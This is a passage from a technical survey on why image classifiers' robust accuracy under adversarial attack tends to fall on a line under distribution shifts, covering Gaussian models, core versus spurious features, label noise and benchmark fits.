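Training data that contains information about Δ can lift classifiers above the line. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, more similar to the shifted one, to the training set. Accuracy rose on the shifted data and fell on the original data, and the classifiers trained with each amount of extra data roughly followed a separate line. This could explain why extra CIFAR-10-like images moved robust models along the line in the benchmark, since such images would contain little information about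 fog or paintings, though web images might contain more.

### What a fixed attack costs after a shift

An attack can move every input towards the boundary, whichever class it belongs to. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studied this with two Gaussian classes and found settings where one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but robust accuracy needs many. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) explains that the best classifier under attack for two Gaussian classes is linear, so considering only linear classifiers does not lower the best achievable robust accuracy.

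An ℓ2 attacker with limit ε can lower the weighted sum for the true class by at most ε‖θ‖, which moves the input a distance ε towards the boundary. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) analyses clean and robust accuracy in this setting without a dataset shift. The calculation below adds Miller and colleagues' shift, leaving out the small sideways term. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. The probits of robust accuracy on the original and shifted data are

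$$r_{\mathrm{ID}}=z-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},\qquad r_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\alpha z-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The table uses a classifier with *z* = 2, a spread of σ = 1 and an attack limit of ε = 0.5.

| Data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7 | 93.3 | 95% |
| Separation halved | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82% |
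| Spread doubled | 84.1 | 77.3 | 92% |
| Separation and spread both halved | 97.7 | 84.1 | 86% |

The attack lowers accuracy by 4.4 points on the original data and by 15 points once the separation has halved. The attacker still moves each input by 0.5, but the centres are now only 1 from the boundary instead of 2, so the attack can push many more inputs across it. Doubling the spread lowers clean accuracy by exactly as much as halving the separation, but the attack then lowers accuracy by only 6.8 points.

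Lower contrast brings all pixel values closer together, so it resembles the last row, where clean accuracy doesn't change but the same attack is twice as large relative to the picture. Fog also reduces contrast, while noise mainly adds spread. This could explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 30 points or more under fog and contrast but by only 8 to 12 under noise.

Combining the two formulas shows how robust accuracy on the shifted data depends on robust accuracy on the original data:

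$$r_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,r_{\mathrm{ID}}-\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\gamma\sigma}$$

This is again a line with slope α/γ, but it lies below the clean line whenever the separation shrinks. The attacker computes a different change for each classifier, but the relation stays linear because every classifier loses the same distance ε.

An ℓ∞ attacker, by contrast, can lower the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Classifiers that spread their weight over many inputs lose more than classifiers that use a few, so clean accuracy no longer determines robust accuracy. The relation becomes

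$$r_{\mathrm{OOD}}=\frac{r_{\mathrm{ID}}-(1-\alpha)\,z}{\gamma}$$

If two classifiers have equal robust accuracy on the original data and the shift shrinks the separation, the one with higher clean accuracy has lower robust accuracy on the shifted data. For example, if two classifiers both have 50% robust accuracy but have clean accuracies of 84% and 76%, halving the separation lowers their robust accuracies to 31% and 36%, respectively.

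Several of the matched comparisons show the same pattern. Variation regularisation and LoRA fine-tuning both gave lower clean accuracy than their baselines and kept more robust accuracy under shift, while adaptive smoothing raised clean accuracy and moved below the line. The effect is much smaller in real networks than in the example. Variation regularisation lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by ten points and raised its AER by only 1.5 points. Max-margin training is a mild exception, because it raised clean accuracy without lowering AER.

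### Core and spurious features

The two-cloud model treats all features alike. In photographs, some features belong to the object, and others, such as water behind a duck, only tend to appear with it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) call the first kind core features and the second kind spurious features, and ask which kind adversarial training favours.

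They use linear regression, where the model predicts a number *Y* instead of a class. *Y* depends only on the core features, plus noise, but the spurious features correlate with the core ones. For an attack with limit ε in the ℓp norm, they prove that the average squared error under attack equals

$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

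Here σθ is the typical error without an attack, *c*₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁². The attack adds a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ2 attack penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, an ℓ1 attack penalises the largest absolute weight, and an ℓ∞ attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose, for example, that a spurious feature is nearly a copy of the only core feature. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each gives almost the same predictions. Splitting the weight lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71 and the largest weight from 1 to 0.5, so training against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks favours the split. The sum of the weights stays at 1, so training against ℓ∞ attacks does not. But if the spurious feature has three times the scale, putting a weight of one-third on it alone gives almost the same predictions, and the sum falls to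 one-third. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then favours the spurious feature too.

Moayeri and colleagues confirm this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. As ε grows, models trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks put a larger share of their weight on the spurious features, but models trained against ℓ∞ attacks do so only after the spurious features are scaled up. When the correlation between core and spurious features breaks, models that use all five features always lose more than models that use only the core ones.

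They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half of them ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions damage both object and background, all networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which places objects in unusual settings, adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than ordinary ones.

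Two more tests changed only the background. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto other backgrounds, from the same class or random classes. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than an ordinary network of the same design, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water, and 95% of its training images have the matching background. When bird and background did not match, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks.

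In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class. When tint was more strongly correlated with class in both the training and test images, ordinary networks were more accurate under attack, and this accuracy rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. A spurious feature can therefore raise robust accuracy on the original data, but the gain should disappear on shifted data where the feature no longer predicts the class.

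These results are for shifted images that were not attacked, so they do not show whether robust accuracy follows a line. The explanation also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raises accuracy on sketches. Sketches usually lack a background, so a network that relied more on backgrounds should do worse on them. Greater reliance on shape may outweigh the effect of the missing background, but nobody has separated the two effects.

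### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

Some of the ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, which Moayeri and colleagues' theorem does not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible reason. It again considers classification with two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious feature agrees with probability ζ. Each feature has a separability *m* = **μ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**μ**, which is large when its two Gaussians are far apart relative to their spread.

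Adversarial training updates the attack at every step, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages:

1. They find the best linear classifier for the clean training data and move every training point against it by a fixed amount ε.
2. They find the best linear classifier for the moved points and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

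The direction of the move, Δ* = (δ₁, δ₂), depends on the norm. An ℓ2 perturbation is parallel to the first classifier's weight vector, so it mostly weakens the features that this classifier uses most. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount, regardless of how much the classifier relies on it.

Their main theorem describes the second classifier's weights, which are proportional to Σ₁⁻¹(**μ**₁ − εδ₁) on the core feature and Σ₂⁻¹(*c***μ**₂ − εδ₂) on the spurious one. The number *c* solves

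$$c=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\phi(c)\Big)$$

$$\phi(c)=\frac{(m_1-2\varepsilon n_1-c\,\varepsilon n_2+\varepsilon^2n_3)(c\,m_2-\varepsilon n_2)}{m_1+c^2m_2-2\varepsilon n_1-2c\,\varepsilon n_2+\varepsilon^2n_3}$$

with *n*₁ = **μ**₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁, *n*₂ = **μ**₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂ and *n*₃ = Δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ*. (The theorem as printed has the first classifier's coefficient in place of *c* in two spots, but the proof leads to this form.) The first part inside the tanh grows with ζ and pulls the classifier towards the spurious feature. The second part pulls back, because the core feature already does much of the work.

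Solving the equation with one-dimensional, unit-variance features shows how the effect changes sign. The table uses an ℓ∞ perturbation of ε = 0.1, ten times the value in the paper's plots, to make the changes visible.

| Agreement of spurious feature with label (ζ) | Distance of class centres from zero: core, spurious | Spurious weight relative to core weight | Accuracy on balanced data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
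| 70% | 1, 1 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 83.1 → 83.4 |
| 95% | 2, 1 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 96.4 → 96.5 |
| 95% | 1, 2 | 0.89 → 1.26 | 63.0 → 57.9 |

The perturbation helps slightly when the spurious correlation is moderate or the core feature is easier to separate. It does considerable harm when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. Moayeri and colleagues' condition on scale resembles this second case.

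Wang and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data with two features and found similar patterns when they updated the perturbation at every training step. They ran no experiments on images, where separability is hard to measure. Like Moayeri and colleagues, they measured clean accuracy after the shift, so their theorem predicts which features a classifier will use but not how well it will resist attacks on shifted data.

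### Noisy labels and the wrong line

Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as accuracy on the original data rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen, which requires wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features (features with no bearing on the label). A model that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones. The useful features can't help with that, so the model puts weight on nuisance features. A shift that changes only those features then disturbs its predictions.

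Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that uses *n* nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and *M* in size. The shift moves these features against the classifier's weights, with an average alignment of at least γ (not the spread factor above) and random variation σ. If no input in the predicted class has a score above *C*, the shift flips the prediction for such an input with probability at least

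$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

provided that *C* is at most τγ*n*. The number of nuisance features matters a great deal. With τ = *M* = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *C* = 1, the bound is 34% for 30 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and more than 99.9% for 100.

More training data can make this worse because it adds more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, a larger training set raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted data when there was no label noise. With label noise, it still raised accuracy on the original data but lowered it on the shifted data.

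They found the same reversal on images. One experiment used satellite pictures with an artificial link between region and label, and a label-noise rate of 0.5. Across more than 400 networks, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data were negatively correlated when the networks fitted all the noisy labels. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels. An experiment with coloured digits gave similar results, and a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the line's slope.

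Sanyal and colleagues used no adversarial attacks, but adversarial training may itself create some label noise. Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer fit their labels. If the same happens to training images, a network that memorises the mislabelled ones might lose robustness under shift. The strong positive trends in the benchmark suggest that any such effect is too weak to make the slope negative.

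### How well the explanations fit the benchmark

How closely the benchmark's models follow a line depends on the shift, and the tight fits are the easiest to explain. In a 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on each of its three closest natural variants, for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The two-cloud model accounts for such a fit if the shift is unrelated to anything the models learned and only slightly changes the data's covariance. New pictures from the same or a similar source plausibly meet both conditions.

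Slopes below one also fit the theory, since α/γ is below one whenever a shift reduces the separation relative to the spread. The preprint's slopes are 0.64 for natural shifts and 0.79 for corruptions, but they come from raw percentages, so they aren't direct estimates of α/γ. Converting the accuracies of the one-step model and the best Wide ResNet to probits gives a slope of 0.61 for clean accuracy and 0.74 for robust accuracy, whereas the illustration with an ℓ2 attack has equal slopes. The illustration does place the robust line below the clean one, as in the data, where the intercepts are −0.54 for robust accuracy and −0.21 for clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because it uses only two models, and the data involve ten classes and an ℓ∞ attack.

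The weaker fits seem to have more than one cause. For robust accuracy, R² is 0.97 under fog, 0.92 under contrast, 0.86 under Gaussian noise and 0.81 under impulse noise, and it drops further when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models. In the ℓ∞ version of the illustration, differences in clean accuracy scatter the models more when the separation shrinks more, which could explain the results for fog and contrast. Noise barely changes the separation, so Miller and colleagues' covariance argument is a better explanation for it.

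The covariance argument may also explain why adversarial training makes models more predictable under noise. For clean accuracy under the three noise corruptions, R² is at most 0.34 for ordinary models, but 0.44, 0.84 and 0.91 for adversarially trained ones. In the linear theory, adversarial training penalises large weights, and smaller weights limit how much added noise can disturb a classifier. If adversarial training has a similar effect on networks, it should bring them closer to a common line. Part of the difference in R² could also come from the choice of models or from the axes, since Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages while Miller and colleagues fitted probits.

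None of these theories explains several other results:

- Under contrast and impulse noise, robust accuracy follows its line more closely than clean accuracy does (R² of 0.92 against 0.70, and 0.81 against 0.44). The illustration suggests the opposite for contrast. Robust accuracy varies more widely among these models, which raises R², but nobody has checked whether that is the whole reason.
- ViT-B lies above the line on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A linear classifier has no architecture, so the theories can't distinguish a vision transformer from a convolutional network.
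- One HAT model lost well over half of its robust accuracy under noise while apparently keeping its clean accuracy, and other models trained with the same method did not.
- The slope is about 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on ImageNet. The theories take α and γ as given and have no way to compute them from a set of images.

Researchers could test the margin explanation directly by measuring how far images lie from a model's decision boundary before and after each shift. If the explanation is right, the typical distance should shrink most under fog and contrast, and models whose distances shrink less should lie above the line.
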